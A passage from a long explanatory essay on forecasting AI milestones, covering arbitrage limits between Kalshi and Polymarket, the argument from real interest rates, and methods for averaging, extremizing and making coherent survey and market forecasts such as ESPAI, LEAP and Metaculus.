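No such swap exists between Kalshi and Polymarket, so arbitrage between them is always the slow kind. It is unclear whether gaps between venues have narrowed since Gebele and Matthes' data ended in August 2025, but there are reasons to expect some narrowing. Astral Codex Ten reports that AI systems now bet on hundreds of markets a week, so finding a mispriced contract no longer takes a person several hours. One founder said that an AI had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months, and that it couldn't do so again because it had already taken most of the easy money. Faster searching should shrink gaps that survive because nobody has noticed them, but not a gap that survives because it pays only 1.3% a year.

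### OpenAI's announcement on Kalshi and Polymarket

In early 2025, a YES contract on OpenAI announcing AGI that year traded at 24 cents on Kalshi and 27 cents on Polymarket. Could a trader have profited from the difference?

The trade is to buy YES on Kalshi for 24 cents and NO on Polymarket for 73 cents, or 97 cents in all. According to *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026), Kalshi's fee per contract is 0.07 × p × (1 − p), where p is the price in dollars, which is about 1.3 cents here. Polymarket charged no trading fees at the time, and although it now charges them in some categories, it still exempts geopolitics and world events. The quoted prices were probably midpoints, so buying both shares would have cost up to another cent. The total is then about 99.3 cents, for a profit of 0.7 cents by the end of the year. Interest on the Kalshi share would have added less than a cent. The return is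 well under 4%, so the gap wasn't worth closing.

To earn 4% a year over the remaining eleven months or so, the trader would have needed about 3.5 cents on top of the fee and the spread, so the two venues could have been almost six points apart without giving anyone a reason to trade. For a contract that pays three years from now, the gap could be about 14 points if the positions earn no interest. A gap between Kalshi and Polymarket that is too small to trade on is not evidence that their traders disagree. In early 2025 the gap was three points and Polymarket had the higher price, as the difference in interest would suggest, though a single pair of prices is weak evidence.

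Contracts on an announcement before 2027 have been priced even closer together, at 15% on Kalshi in April 2026 and 14% on a Polymarket page that may date from another month. Kalshi's fee at 15% is 0.9 cents, which would use up nearly all of a one-cent gap.

The profit also isn't certain, because different people settle the two contracts. Kalshi uses OpenAI as its source and has a committee that reviews outcomes. On Polymarket, anyone can propose a result, and if someone disputes it, holders of a cryptocurrency token called UMA vote on the outcome. Saguillo and colleagues point out that large holders can influence these votes. Suppose OpenAI's chief executive writes that the company has "basically built AGI". If the token holders accept that as an announcement and Kalshi's committee doesn't, a trader with YES on Kalshi and NO on Polymarket loses money on both shares. If the decisions go the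 other way, both shares pay.

Let a be the chance that both shares lose and b the chance that both win. The pair then pays 1 − a + b dollars on average instead of exactly $1. A trade that would otherwise earn 0.7 cents loses money on average if a exceeds b by more than 0.7 percentage points. People in the industry use the word AGI so loosely that a cautious trader could easily estimate a larger difference.

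### Other barriers

Rules can differ in ways that even careful readers miss. Kalshi and Polymarket have both sold contracts on the highest temperature in New York City, but Kalshi used the reading from Central Park and Polymarket used the one from LaGuardia Airport, which is often different. Gebele and Matthes' matching system treated the two as the same event, and so did the person checking its work. AGI contracts leave more room for such differences because they depend on how "AGI" is interpreted, not on a measured number.

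Limits on position size reduce the reward for reading the rules closely. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* lists position constraints among the differences between Kalshi and Polymarket. If a trader could put only $25,000 into the 95-cent example, the profit would be about $1,300, paid after four years. That is too little for a professional who has to study two sets of rules, open two accounts and move money between dollars and cryptocurrency.

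Polymarket and Kalshi have also had largely separate customers. American regulators acted against Polymarket in January 2022, while Kalshi is a regulated US exchange that identifies its customers. But Polymarket now runs a US market, where the contracts still open on 27 November 2026 were worth about $360 million, up by about half in a week, according to EconoTimes' *Polymarket U.S. Market Open Interest Stands Near $360 Million* (2026). As more people can trade on both venues, the gaps caused by their separate customers should shrink.

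Traders can't lock in a profit from a price gap between Manifold and a real-money market, because Manifold uses play money. Suppose Manifold prices an event at 14% and Kalshi prices the same event at 24%. A trader could buy YES with play money on Manifold and NO with dollars on Kalshi, but if the event happens, the points won on Manifold won't offset the dollars lost on Kalshi. The trader can still treat Manifold's price as a hint and buy NO on Kalshi, but that is an ordinary risky bet. Metaculus has only scores, so there is nothing to buy or sell there.

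No one can trade a survey either, so someone who thinks that LEAP's forecast of 2050 for AGI or ESPAI's forecast of 2116 for full automation of labor is far too late has no contract to buy. Kalshi's longest contract on an OpenAI announcement runs only to the end of 2029, when LEAP's experts think AGI is still unlikely, so most of the disagreement is about years that have no market price.

Longer contracts wouldn't help much without interest. A trader who gives AGI by 2050 a 50% chance and can earn 4% elsewhere wouldn't trade a contract on it priced between about 20 and 80 cents. With Kalshi's 3.5% interest, that range would narrow to about 45 to 55 cents, which is precise enough to be useful, but the trader would have to count on Kalshi paying a similar rate for 24 years.

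### When a dollar is worth less after AGI

We have assumed so far that a dollar is worth the same whether or not the event happens, but this may be wrong for a milestone that would transform the economy. An extra dollar will matter less to the winner of a bet on AGI if AI makes everyone much richer, and it won't matter at all if AI kills everyone.

Let v be the value of a dollar if the event happens, relative to its value if it doesn't, and ignore interest. A YES share bought at price P gains 1 − P dollars with probability q and loses P dollars with probability 1 − q. The trader breaks even when q × v × (1 − P) equals (1 − q) × P, which gives

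P = qv / (qv + 1 − q)

If a dollar is worth as much after AGI as it would be without it (v = 1), the price equals the trader's belief. If it is worth half as much (v = 0.5), a trader who gives AGI a 50% chance will pay at most 33 cents for a contract that pays $1 if AGI arrives, so the price would understate the trader's forecast by 17 points.

The effect can also run the other way. Someone who expects to lose a job to AI will need money most if AGI arrives, so v might be 2. That person would pay 67 cents for the same share, as a kind of insurance. It is unclear which type of trader dominates, so there is no reliable correction. The problem is smallest for contracts on an announcement, since OpenAI saying it has AGI would not by itself make anyone rich or unemployed. It would be much larger for a contract on full automation of labor.

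### The argument from interest rates

Prediction markets are tiny next to the market for government bonds, where investors have trillions of dollars at stake and no resolution rules to argue over. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish argued in 2023 that long-term interest rates show whether investors expect transformative AI, and that rates at the time showed they didn't.

The argument concerns real rates, meaning interest after inflation. People save partly to have more later. If they expect to be much richer in twenty years, they have less reason to save now and more reason to borrow. If they expect to be dead, they have no reason to save at all. Either way, lenders become scarce and the real rate rises. Economists summarise this in a standard formula:

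real rate ≈ impatience + γ × expected growth + yearly risk of extinction

Here γ measures how quickly the value of an extra dollar falls as people get richer. This fall makes v less than 1 in the betting example. If γ is 1 and a person's spending doubles, v is one half.

Suppose impatience is 1%, γ is 1 and people expect growth of 2% a year, which makes the real rate about 3%. If they become convinced that AI will raise growth to 10% a year in 15 years, average expected growth over the next 30 years rises to 6%, and the 30-year real rate should rise to about 7%. If they instead expect no change in growth but an extinction risk of 5% a year over the second half of the period, that would add about 2.5 points to the original 3%, so the argument covers both good and bad outcomes. In early 2023, the real rate on 30-year US government bonds was below 2%. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish also compared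 countries and found that real rates tend to be higher where forecasters expect faster growth, which is evidence that the mechanism works for ordinary changes in growth.

Bond investors would have a strong incentive to correct a mistake. If the real yield on a 30-year bond that pays everything at the end rose from 1.5% to 5.5%, its price would fall by more than two thirds. Anyone who had bet against the bond would make a large profit as soon as other investors started expecting AGI, even if it hadn't arrived yet.

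Critics dispute this point most. Other investors may not change their minds until shortly before the event, and a bet against bonds costs money every year until they do. An investor who was right about AGI in 2023 but fifteen years ahead of everyone else could lose heavily. The trader with a four-year arbitrage has much the same problem, except that the bond investor doesn't know the payout date. The argument also depends on investors having considered transformative AI and rejected the idea. Perhaps most of them had not considered it. In that case, low rates reflect what investors paid attention to and are little evidence of how soon AGI will come.

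Another objection is that the formula assumes everyone shares in the growth. If people expect AI to take their wages while the owners of capital get rich, they have a strong reason to save now, which pushes rates down. Companies that borrow to build data centres push rates up. Real rates also move with government borrowing, ageing populations and central bank policy, so a rise of one or two points couldn't be attributed to AI with any confidence. The argument is much better for ruling things out, because real rates below 2% are hard to reconcile with a bond market in which most investors expected explosive growth or extinction within thirty years.

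That conclusion applies only to the views of investors in early 2023. Metaculus' median date for general AI has since moved a decade closer, so repeating the test would require current real rates. A rise in rates would also widen the no-trade band in prediction markets, because r is the return a trader can earn elsewhere. At 4% a year, the band on a four-year contract is 14.5 cents wide, and at 10% it is about 32 cents. If investors became convinced that AI was about to transform the economy and interest rates rose as a result, prices on long-dated AI contracts would become a less precise measure of traders' beliefs, unless the venues raised the interest they pay to match.

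## Averaging forecasts and extremizing the result

Trading does not bring forecasts of distant milestones into agreement, so a reader who wants a single figure has to calculate it. Survey organisers must do the same with respondents' answers before publishing a headline date. Most people take an average, but there are several kinds, and forecasters disagree so much about AI that the choice can move a date by years or decades.

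### Three kinds of average

The arithmetic mean is the sum of the probabilities divided by the number of forecasters. The median is the middle probability when they are sorted. The mean of log-odds method converts each probability to log-odds, averages those, and converts the result back to a probability. It is also called the geometric mean of odds, because multiplying the odds together and taking the root (the square root for two forecasters, the cube root for three) gives the same combined odds.

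Forecasts of 1% and 10% have odds of 1/99 and 1/9. Averaging their log-odds is equivalent to taking the square root of the product of the odds, which is about 0.0335, or a probability of 3.2%. The arithmetic mean is 5.5%. Adamczewski shows that if the lower forecast drops to 0.1%, the arithmetic mean barely moves, to 5.05%, but the mean of log-odds falls to 1.0%. With only two forecasts the median equals the arithmetic mean, so the last two rows of this table add a third forecaster at 40%.

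| Forecasts | Arithmetic mean | Median | Mean of log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, 10% | 5.5% | 5.5% | 3.2% |
| 0.1%, 10% | 5.05% | 5.05% | 1.0% |
| 1%, 10%, 40% | 17.0% | 10% | 8.3% |
| 0.1%, 10%, 40% | 16.7% | 10% | 4.0% |

With the mean of log-odds, the single answer of 0.1% cuts the result by half. That is appropriate if the person who gave it knows something the others don't, but the median is safer if that person is careless or overconfident.

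The mean of log-odds also handles new evidence better, because it gives the same result whether forecasters update before or after averaging. Suppose forecasters at 1% and 10% both learn of a result they agree is nine times as likely if the event will happen as if it won't. This multiplies their odds by nine, so they move to 8.3% and 50%. The mean of log-odds for the new forecasts is 23%, and updating the old average of 3.2% also gives 23%. The arithmetic mean gives 29% if they update before averaging and 34% if they update afterward.

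The post *Average probabilities, not log odds* argues the opposite. Suppose someone who knows nothing about the subject hears 1% from one expert and 10% from another, and doesn't know which to trust. If each expert is equally likely to be the one to believe, the probability of the event is the average of the two forecasts, 5.5%. That reasoning is sound when the forecasts are rival answers, as with two models built on incompatible assumptions. It is weaker when each expert has part of the evidence, because then neither is simply the right one to believe.

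Another advantage of the arithmetic mean for forecasts of dates is that the averages for separate periods add up to the average for the combined period. Suppose one forecaster gives a milestone a 1% chance before 2030 and 9% in the 2030s, while another gives 20% and 60%. Their chances of seeing it before 2040 are 10% and 80%. Averaging log-odds gives 4.8% and 27.8% for the two periods, which add up to 32.6%, but it gives 40% for the whole stretch before 2040. The arithmetic means for the two periods are 10.5% and 34.5%, which add up to 45%, the arithmetic mean for the whole stretch.

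When every forecast lies between 10% and 90%, the two means usually differ by less than three percentage points. The choice between them matters mainly for very unlikely or nearly certain events, including any milestone in the first few years of a forecast.

### Averaging a whole curve

A forecast of a date is a curve of cumulative probability over time. Two such curves can be combined by averaging either the probabilities at each year or the years at each probability. Suppose one forecaster is sure that a milestone will arrive between 2028 and 2032, with every moment in between equally likely, and another thinks the same about 2030 to 2090.

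| | First forecaster | Second forecaster | Average of probabilities at each year | Average of years at each probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% date | 2029 | 2045 | 2030 | 2037 |
| 50% date | 2030 | 2060 | Late 2031 | 2045 |
| 75% date | 2031 | 2075 | 2060 | 2053 |

The two methods give 50% dates 13 years apart from the same inputs. Averaging the probabilities preserves the disagreement, so the combined curve rises steeply through the first forecaster's whole range, then climbs slowly for decades. Averaging the years treats the disagreement as error around some middle date. In this case it produces a narrower range, centred on a year that the first forecaster thinks is 13 years too late. Averaging probabilities is better for someone who thinks one of the two forecasters is probably right, while averaging years makes sense if both are making noisy guesses at the same thing.

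ESPAI's published dates come from averaging the probabilities for each year. Adamczewski also tried averaging the years, but found the arithmetic mean useless because a few enormous answers push every average date almost infinitely far away.

The median gives the same curve whether it is taken across respondents' probabilities for each year or across their dates for each probability, apart from small differences when the number of respondents is even. For example, if more than half of the respondents' curves have passed 50% by 2050, the median probability for 2050 is above 50% and the median of their 50% dates is before 2050.

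### How much of ESPAI's date comes from the method

Grace and colleagues fitted a gamma curve, which has two adjustable numbers, to each respondent's three answers. Such a curve can pass through any two points but not, in general, through three. Adamczewski found that about 15% of the fits were extremely poor. When a curve couldn't match all three points, it tended to match two and miss the third. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%, which raises the odds several hundredfold.

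Adamczewski replaced these curves with flexible ones that pass through every point a respondent gave. The combined forecast hardly changed, probably because most of the original fits were acceptable. So the fitting misrepresents some respondents' opinions but has little effect on the headline dates.

The mean of log-odds was unusable. The log-odds of a 0% forecast are minus infinity, so a single 0% answer makes the average 0%, and a single 100% answer makes it 100%. If the data contain both, the average is undefined. In nearly every year, many of the ESPAI curves are indistinguishable from 0% or 100%, and many respondents gave those numbers themselves.

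The usual fix is to cap extreme answers, but the result then depends on the cap. Suppose nine people say 30% and one says 0%. The mean of log-odds is 23% if the analyst raises the 0% to 1%, 16% if they raise it to 0.01%, and about 10% if they raise it to one in a million. On the ESPAI data, Adamczewski found that the arithmetic mean gives roughly the same curve as the mean of log-odds with every answer capped to between 10% and 90%. That cap is severe, because the fixed-probabilities form asks about exactly those two figures.

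This left the arithmetic mean and the median, which differ most for full automation of labor (FAOL). For 2040 and 2060, a large majority of respondents' curves are close to zero and a minority are high, so the mean is well above the median. For 2080 and 2100, the answers form two clusters, one near 0% and one near 100%. A mean of 50% then matches almost nobody's opinion, while the median can jump from low to high when a few people's answers move from one cluster to the other. By 2500 most respondents are nearly certain of FAOL, but the remaining doubters pull the mean far below the median. The median curve therefore starts lower and ends higher, which makes it look more confident.

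Adamczewski's pooled forecast, with its 50% date of 2073 instead of the usual 2047, makes two changes at once. It merges FAOL with high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), and it replaces the mean with the median:

| Milestone | Method | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | Arithmetic mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL | Arithmetic mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both merged | Median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

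(The FAOL date of 2110 is Adamczewski's recalculation. Grace and colleagues published 2116.)

The 26-year shift comes almost entirely from the merger. Adamczewski reports that the new method gives "very similar results" for the 50% dates of HLMI and FAOL when it treats them separately. The median mostly changes the later part of the curve. One of the separate curves reaches 80% in 2110 and the other in 2843, so their arithmetic mean would have to reach it between those dates. The merged forecast reaches 80% in 2103, earlier than either curve, and because the flexible curves make so little difference, the median must be responsible.

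The merged date also depends on how the two questions are weighted. More than twice as many people answered the HLMI question as the FAOL question, so Adamczewski resampled the FAOL answers to give the two questions equal weight. Counting every respondent once would have made HLMI answers about 69% of the total and brought the date closer to 2047. Adamczewski has only moderate confidence that merging the questions is an improvement and "very low" confidence that the median is.

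A single curve doesn't show how widely respondents disagreed. For 2048, where the merged forecast is 20%, the middle half of answers ranged from 1% to 60%. For 2103, they ranged from 25% to 100%.

### Why an average can be too cautious

Suppose two people start by giving an event a 50% chance, then each finds some evidence and moves to 70%. Any average of their forecasts is 70%, which is right if they found the same evidence. If they found independent evidence, someone who knew all of it would be more confident than either of them. Each person's evidence raises the odds from 1 to 7/3. Combining the evidence multiplies the odds by 7/3 twice, which gives 49/9, or a probability of about 84%.

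Extremizing corrects for this by pushing an average away from 50%:

p′ = p^a / (p^a + (1 − p)^a)

Here p is the average and a sets the strength of the push. The formula multiplies the log-odds by a, so a = 1 changes nothing. With a = 2, an average of 70% becomes 84%, which is exactly what two people with independent evidence justify. For five such people the right value of a is 5, and 70% becomes 98.6%. But if all five had read the same news story, 70% would still be correct. The forecasts are identical in the two cases, so they aren't enough to determine a.

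*Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (Baron, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) separates this effect from a simpler one. Probabilities can't go above 100%, so random errors near the top of the scale have more room to go down than up. Suppose three people have the same evidence and should all say 95%, but one says 72% and another says 99.3%, which are errors of the same size in log-odds. The arithmetic mean of the three forecasts is 89%, which is too low, but the median and the mean of log-odds both give 95%.

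The other effect is that people who know little about a subject sensibly stay close to 50%, without accounting for what the rest of the group knows. This affects all three averages, so the median and the mean of log-odds may need extremizing too, though less than the arithmetic mean does.

Extremizing isn't always the right correction. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (Lichtendahl and colleagues, 2017) derives the best way to combine forecasts under several assumptions about what forecasters know, and shows that the best combination is sometimes less extreme than the average. Overconfident forecasters are an obvious case. If people who say 90% are right only 75% of the time, pushing their average from 90% to 97% makes the forecast worse.

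### Choosing a starting point and a strength

Pushing a forecast away from 50% assumes that people would have started at 50% without evidence, which is false for most questions. Suppose events of some type happen 10% of the time, and two people who know this each find independent evidence that moves them to 30%. Each piece of evidence multiplies the odds by about 3.9, so their combined forecast should be 62%. With a = 2, the formula above would move their average of 30% in the wrong direction, to 16%.

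The remedy is to extremize away from the base rate, the probability that forecasters would give before looking at the details. If m is the average in log-odds, b is the base rate in log-odds and d is the strength of the push, the result is

b + d × (m − b)

When the base rate is 50%, b is zero and this formula reduces to the ordinary one. With d = 2 and a base rate of 10%, it turns 30% into the correct 62%.

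In *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?*, Neyman and Roughgarden (2021) asked how far to extremize an average forecast when nobody knows how much the experts' information overlaps. In their model, the analyst picks a rule for combining estimates, and an imaginary opponent then gives the experts whatever information makes that rule perform worst.

Unless the opponent is restricted in some way, no rule can guarantee anything. Suppose two people each see a different coin toss and are asked for the chance that the coins show different faces. Each has to say 50%, though together they know the answer. Neyman and Roughgarden exclude cases like this by assuming, roughly, that an expert's information adds less once the others' information is known.

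They then measured how much a rule improves on reporting the base rate, as a share of the improvement possible with all the experts' information. The table gives the share each rule guarantees even against the opponent.

| Experts | Trust one at random | Average them | Average, then push away from the base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 71% | 76% |
| 3 | 33% | 52% | 60% |
| 5 | 20% | 34% | 41% |
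| 7 | 14% | 25% | 31% |

The best extremizing factor grows with the number of experts towards the square root of 3, or about 1.73. Without the base rate, no rule can do much better than plain averaging. The proof applies to estimates of quantities, such as economic growth, and uses squared error. Suppose growth is normally 3% and three models predict 3.5%, 1.5% and −1%. Their average is 1.3%, and moving it 1.5 times as far from 3% gives 0.5%. The proof doesn't cover using the same factor on log-odds.

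A factor of 1.73 is a compromise that limits the worst-case error, and it may be far from the best value for any particular group. The right factor is 1 if the experts all know the same things, and equals the number of experts if their information is independent. Neyman and Roughgarden prove that with ten experts, no fixed factor can guarantee more than about 33% in both situations.

### Tests on questions that have resolved

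The best evidence on extremizing comes from forecasting tournaments that the research branch of the US intelligence community sponsored from 2011. *The Good Judgment Project* (Ungar, Mellors and colleagues, 2012) describes the first year of one team's work. More than 2,000 people forecast the outcomes of dozens of international political events, such as an election in Russia. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone, see other people's forecasts, trade in a prediction market or join a team, with or without training.

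Averaging the forecasts and then extremizing the result, with the extremizing parameter a between 3 and 4, reliably gave the lowest errors. The unextremized median was a close second. Extremizing each person's forecast before averaging did much worse, partly because forecasts of 0% and 100% have infinite log-odds. Asking people how much they knew about each question barely helped, because they were poor at judging their own knowledge relative to the group's.

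*Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model* (Satopää, Baron and colleagues, 2014) tested a method that extremizes the mean of the log-odds. The method beat several common alternatives on forecasts of 69 geopolitical events by more than 1,300 experts. But 69 events are too few to determine precisely how much to extremize. Plausible values of the extremizing factor a ran from about 1.2 to 3.9, which would move an average of 70% to between 73% and 96%.

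A short test can also easily give a misleading result. Suppose events happen 90% of the time when a group says 90%, and an analyst extremizes the group's forecast to 95%. The analyst will score better than the group on nine questions out of ten, but the analyst's average Brier score over many questions will be worse (0.0925 against 0.09). A test with few questions and few upsets will therefore make extremizing look better even when it makes the forecasts worse.

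Metaculus provides more questions. The table gives the Brier scores of five methods on 899 resolved yes-or-no questions, first with more weight on recent forecasts and then with equal weight on all forecasts. Both extremized methods apply Neyman and Roughgarden's factor to the mean of log-odds.

| Method | Recent forecasts count more | All count equally |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.122 | 0.138 |
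| Median | 0.121 | 0.134 |
| Mean of log-odds | 0.116 | 0.130 |
| Extremized away from 50% | 0.111 | 0.126 |
| Extremized away from 36% | 0.106 | 0.120 |

The mean of log-odds beat the arithmetic mean, and extremizing improved it further. Favouring recent forecasts helped more than any switch between the three averages. The last row has an unfair advantage because it uses 36%, the share of those questions that resolved YES, which nobody could have known beforehand. That share had been fairly steady over time, though.

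Extremizing too strongly did not help in an earlier comparison on about 850 Metaculus questions. Setting a to 2.5 barely changed the Brier score and worsened the logarithmic score, which penalizes confident mistakes more heavily. Extremizing worked better in the site's early years. By Metaculus's measure, its forecasters were 22% underconfident before 2020 and only 4% underconfident over the next year or two. The amount of extremizing that suits the older questions would therefore be too much for the newer ones.

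*Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2022) uses four years of data from the geopolitical tournaments to examine why some aggregation methods do better. It splits forecasting errors into bias (a consistent lean in one direction), noise (random error) and missing information. Thirty days before a question resolved, averaging untrained people's probabilities improved their Brier score by about 0.07 by cancelling noise. It also worsened the score by about 0.02 by pulling the result towards 50% and losing information, so the net improvement was 0.05. Averaging on a stretched scale similar to log-odds avoided most of that 0.02 loss.

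Two other methods did better for ordinary forecasters. One uses the amount of disagreement to estimate how much of it is noise, then usually extremizes what remains. In Satopää's *Regularized Aggregation of One-Off Probability Predictions*, it improved on the simple average's Brier score by around 20% in the same tournaments. The other method, prediction markets, did better still in the one year that allowed a comparison, mainly because markets combined more of the traders' scattered information. But Atanasov and colleagues (2017) found that teams' forecasts beat the markets after adjustments that included extremizing and giving more weight to people with good records.

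For superforecasters, no method beat a simple average by a statistically significant margin, which suggests that they had much the same information. Satopää and colleagues also found that people have less private information about events further in the future. Extremizing still helped untrained forecasters at longer ranges, but mostly because their forecasts were too close to 50%. For long-range questions, the researchers suggest giving everyone a base rate first and then averaging their forecasts.

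Their "long" range was about two months, since no question stayed open for more than 180 days. The finding may carry over to AI milestones decades away, because hardly anyone has private information about 2050. Staff at AI companies know about unreleased models, but that knowledge mostly concerns the next year or two. There is also less reason to extremize a Metaculus forecast or a market price than a set of separate opinions, because users can see the current figure and take it into account before adding their own. LEAP's superforecaster median seems the least suitable for extremizing, because it did not improve superforecasters' results in the tournaments.

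### Estimating how much forecasters share

How far to extremize an average depends on how much information the forecasters share, so some researchers ask questions that help reveal it. Palley and Soll (2019), in *Extracting the Wisdom of Crowds When Information Is Shared*, ask each person for a forecast and a guess at the average of everyone else's forecasts. People draw on both shared and private information when making their own forecasts, but have to rely more on shared information when guessing what others will forecast. The gap between the average forecast and the average guess is therefore a sign of private information that a plain average underweights.

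The simplest version of their method, minimal pivoting, adds that gap to the average forecast. If people on average say 60% and expect others to say 55%, the result is 65%. If they expect others to say 60% too, the forecast stays at 60%. Unlike ordinary extremizing, this can move a forecast in either direction, and it doesn't need a base rate or a record of past forecasts.

*Eliciting and Aggregating Forecasts When Information is Shared* reports three experiments, one in a controlled setting and two on real-world questions, in which minimal pivoting could beat the crowd's average by a significant margin. In the controlled setting, where people estimated a coin's bias, Palley and Soll found that the method worked best when the true figure was close to 50% and less well near 0% or 100%. In *Neutral Pivoting*, Rilling (2024) argues that minimal pivoting leaves some of the crowd's bias uncorrected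 and proposes a stronger correction.

*A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) applies a similar idea to questions with a right answer. Suppose 60% of people answer yes when asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, but on average people expect 75% to answer yes. The method picks "no" because it is "surprisingly popular", with 40% of the votes instead of the expected 25%. This is correct because the capital is Harrisburg. "No" gets more votes than expected because people who know the capital also know that many others will get it wrong, while those who think it is Philadelphia expect nearly everyone to agree.

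MIT reported that the method made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote, and 24.2% fewer than a confidence-weighted vote, on questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin diagnoses and art prices. Somebody could already know the answer to most of those questions, unlike the question of when AGI will arrive. An informed minority might have better evidence about the next few years, so the near-term LEAP questions would be a good place to try pivoting. The institute would only need to ask panelists for both their own probability and their guess at the panel's average. Its scenario question asked them only to predict how the panel would answer, which isn't enough.

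### Why extremizing can't settle a dispute over dates

As *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy* notes, the standard formula leaves 0%, 50% and 100% unchanged whatever the value of a, so extremizing a cumulative curve at every year can't move its median date. It lowers the probabilities before that date and raises those after it, which makes the curve steeper.

The LEAP experts' curve for AGI has 25%, 50% and 75% dates of 2039, 2050 and 2065. Extremizing with a = 2 changes the chances for those years to 10%, 50% and 90%. The new 25% and 75% dates are the years when the original curve was at 36.6% and 63.4%, because the formula turns those into 25% and 75%. Linear interpolation between the published points puts them in about 2044 and 2058. The middle half of the forecast shrinks from 26 years to 14, and the median is still 2050.

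The same treatment narrows the Metaculus forecast for general AI. In the copy made between July and October 2026, the 75% date would move from October 2036 to about the start of 2034.

| | Before extremizing | After extremizing (a = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, 75% date | October 2036 | Early 2034 |
| LEAP experts, 25% date | 2039 | 2044 |
| Gap between them | About 2 years | About 10 years |

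Extremizing each forecast separately has made two sources that already disagreed look much harder to reconcile. Extremizing their average instead wouldn't help, because the averaging rule would already have determined the combined median.

Pushing away from a base rate other than 50% does move the median, but the result depends on the base rate. Pushing LEAP's 50% for 2050 away from the 27% given by Laplace's rule, with a factor of 1.73, raises it to 67%, so the median comes earlier. Someone who extrapolates the recent trend might start at 80%, and the same factor would lower LEAP's 50% to 27%, making the median later. The more sceptical forecaster ends up with the earlier date because the panel's 50% is evidence for AGI relative to a 27% starting point and evidence against it relative to 80%.

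We can also extremize the dates themselves. Satopää and Ungar (2015) developed the method for forecasts of quantities, which it pushes away from a starting point, the value people would expect before seeing any evidence. If the average forecast is 2045 and the starting point is 2060, a factor of 1.5 gives mid-2037. If the starting point is 2035, the same factor gives 2050. Forecasters in the Persuasion Tournament disagreed about which stretch of AI's history to start from, so choosing a starting point brings back the disagreement the calculation was meant to resolve.

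## Making related forecasts logically consistent

Averaging and extremizing work on one question at a time, so the combined forecasts for related questions can contradict each other. In 2023, for example, ESPAI's respondents on average gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) an 18.3% chance within ten years and full automation of labor (FAOL) a 6.0% chance. Machines that can do every task should also be able to do every occupation, so the second probability should be at least as high as the first. One remedy is to adjust the numbers as little as possible to make them obey the rules of probability. The adjusted set always scores better in total than the original, though the gain can be tiny.

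### The rules

The table lists the main rules for a set of AI forecasts. The figures in the last column are invented.

| Rule | Formula | A breach |
|---|---|---|
| A stricter milestone is no likelier than a looser one that it implies | P(stricter) ≤ P(looser) | 40% for AI that can do every job by 2040, 30% for AI that can do every office job by then |
| A later deadline is no less likely than an earlier one | P(by 2030) ≤ P(by 2035) | 30% by 2030, 25% by 2035 |
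| An event and its opposite add up to 100% | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 45% that AGI arrives by 2040, 65% that it doesn't |
| Conditional forecasts multiply out | P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 50% for AGI by 2040, 60% for economic growth above 15% a year if it arrives, 20% for both |
| An overall forecast is the weighted average of its conditional ones | P(B) = P(A) × P(B given A) + P(not A) × P(B given not A) | 60% for AGI by 2040 if chip production keeps doubling, 30% if it doesn't, 70% overall |

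A conditional forecast gives the probability of one event if another happens. In the fourth row, a 50% chance of AGI times a 60% chance of rapid growth after AGI gives a 30% chance of both, not the 20% forecast. This shows that the three numbers conflict, but not which is wrong. The forecaster could raise the chance of both to 30%, lower the chance of AGI to 33%, or lower the chance of rapid growth after AGI to 40%.

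The third rule extends to any list of outcomes that covers every possibility without overlaps. In Hess and Levine's (2024) weather example, the chances of warm rain and cold rain have to add up to the chance of rain.

If each person's forecasts are coherent and everyone answers the same questions, the arithmetic mean of their forecasts is coherent too. This can fail when people answer different questions. *Scalable Algorithms for Aggregating Disparate Forecasts of Probability*, by Predd, Kulkarni and colleagues, gives an example. Alice gives event A 75% and event B 20%. Bob gives A 60% and both events together 40%. Chris gives B 0% and both together 0%. Each person's forecasts are coherent, but the averages are 67.5% for A, 10% for B and 20% for both, which is impossible because both events together can't be more likely than B. ESPAI has the same weakness, because different respondents answered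 the HLMI and FAOL questions.

### Why some coherent set always does better

The Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti showed that an incoherent set of forecasts is worse than some coherent set in every possible outcome, if the score is total squared error. Suppose a forecaster gives a stricter milestone 40% and a looser one that it implies 30%. The nearest pair that obeys the rule is 35% for each. Only three outcomes are possible, because the stricter milestone can't happen without the looser one:

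| What happens | Error of 40% and 30% | Error of 35% and 35% |
|---|---|---|
| Neither milestone | 0.16 + 0.09 = 0.25 | 0.1225 + 0.1225 = 0.245 |
| Only the looser one | 0.16 + 0.49 = 0.65 | 0.1225 + 0.4225 = 0.545 |
| Both | 0.36 + 0.49 = 0.85 | 0.4225 + 0.4225 = 0.845 |

The reason is visible on a square graph with the stricter milestone's probability along the bottom and the looser one's up the side. The three possible outcomes are three corners of the square, and the coherent forecasts fill the triangle between them. A forecast of 40% for the stricter milestone and 30% for the looser one lies just outside the triangle. Moving it to the nearest point on the triangle's edge brings it closer to all three corners. The squared distance to a corner is the error if that outcome happens, so the move reduces the error whichever outcome happens.

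The drawing also shows the guaranteed gain, which is the square of the distance moved. Each forecast moved by 0.05, so the gain is at least 0.05² + 0.05² = 0.005, which is the gain in the first and last rows. Because the distance is squared, doubling the breach quadruples the guaranteed gain, and small breaches give very small gains.

*Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (Predd, Osherson and colleagues, 2007) extended the result from squared error to every continuous proper scoring rule. A rule is proper if people expect their best score when they report what they really believe. Squared error is proper. For example, someone who believes 60% expects a squared error of 0.24 by saying 60% and 0.2425 by saying 65%. The absolute difference between forecast and outcome is not proper, because the same person would expect 0.48 by saying 60% and 0.47 by saying 65%. The paper also proved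 the converse, that no other forecast can match or beat a coherent one in every outcome. Its proof assumes that the total penalty is the sum of the separate scores, but *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules* (2021) describes later proofs that need much weaker conditions.
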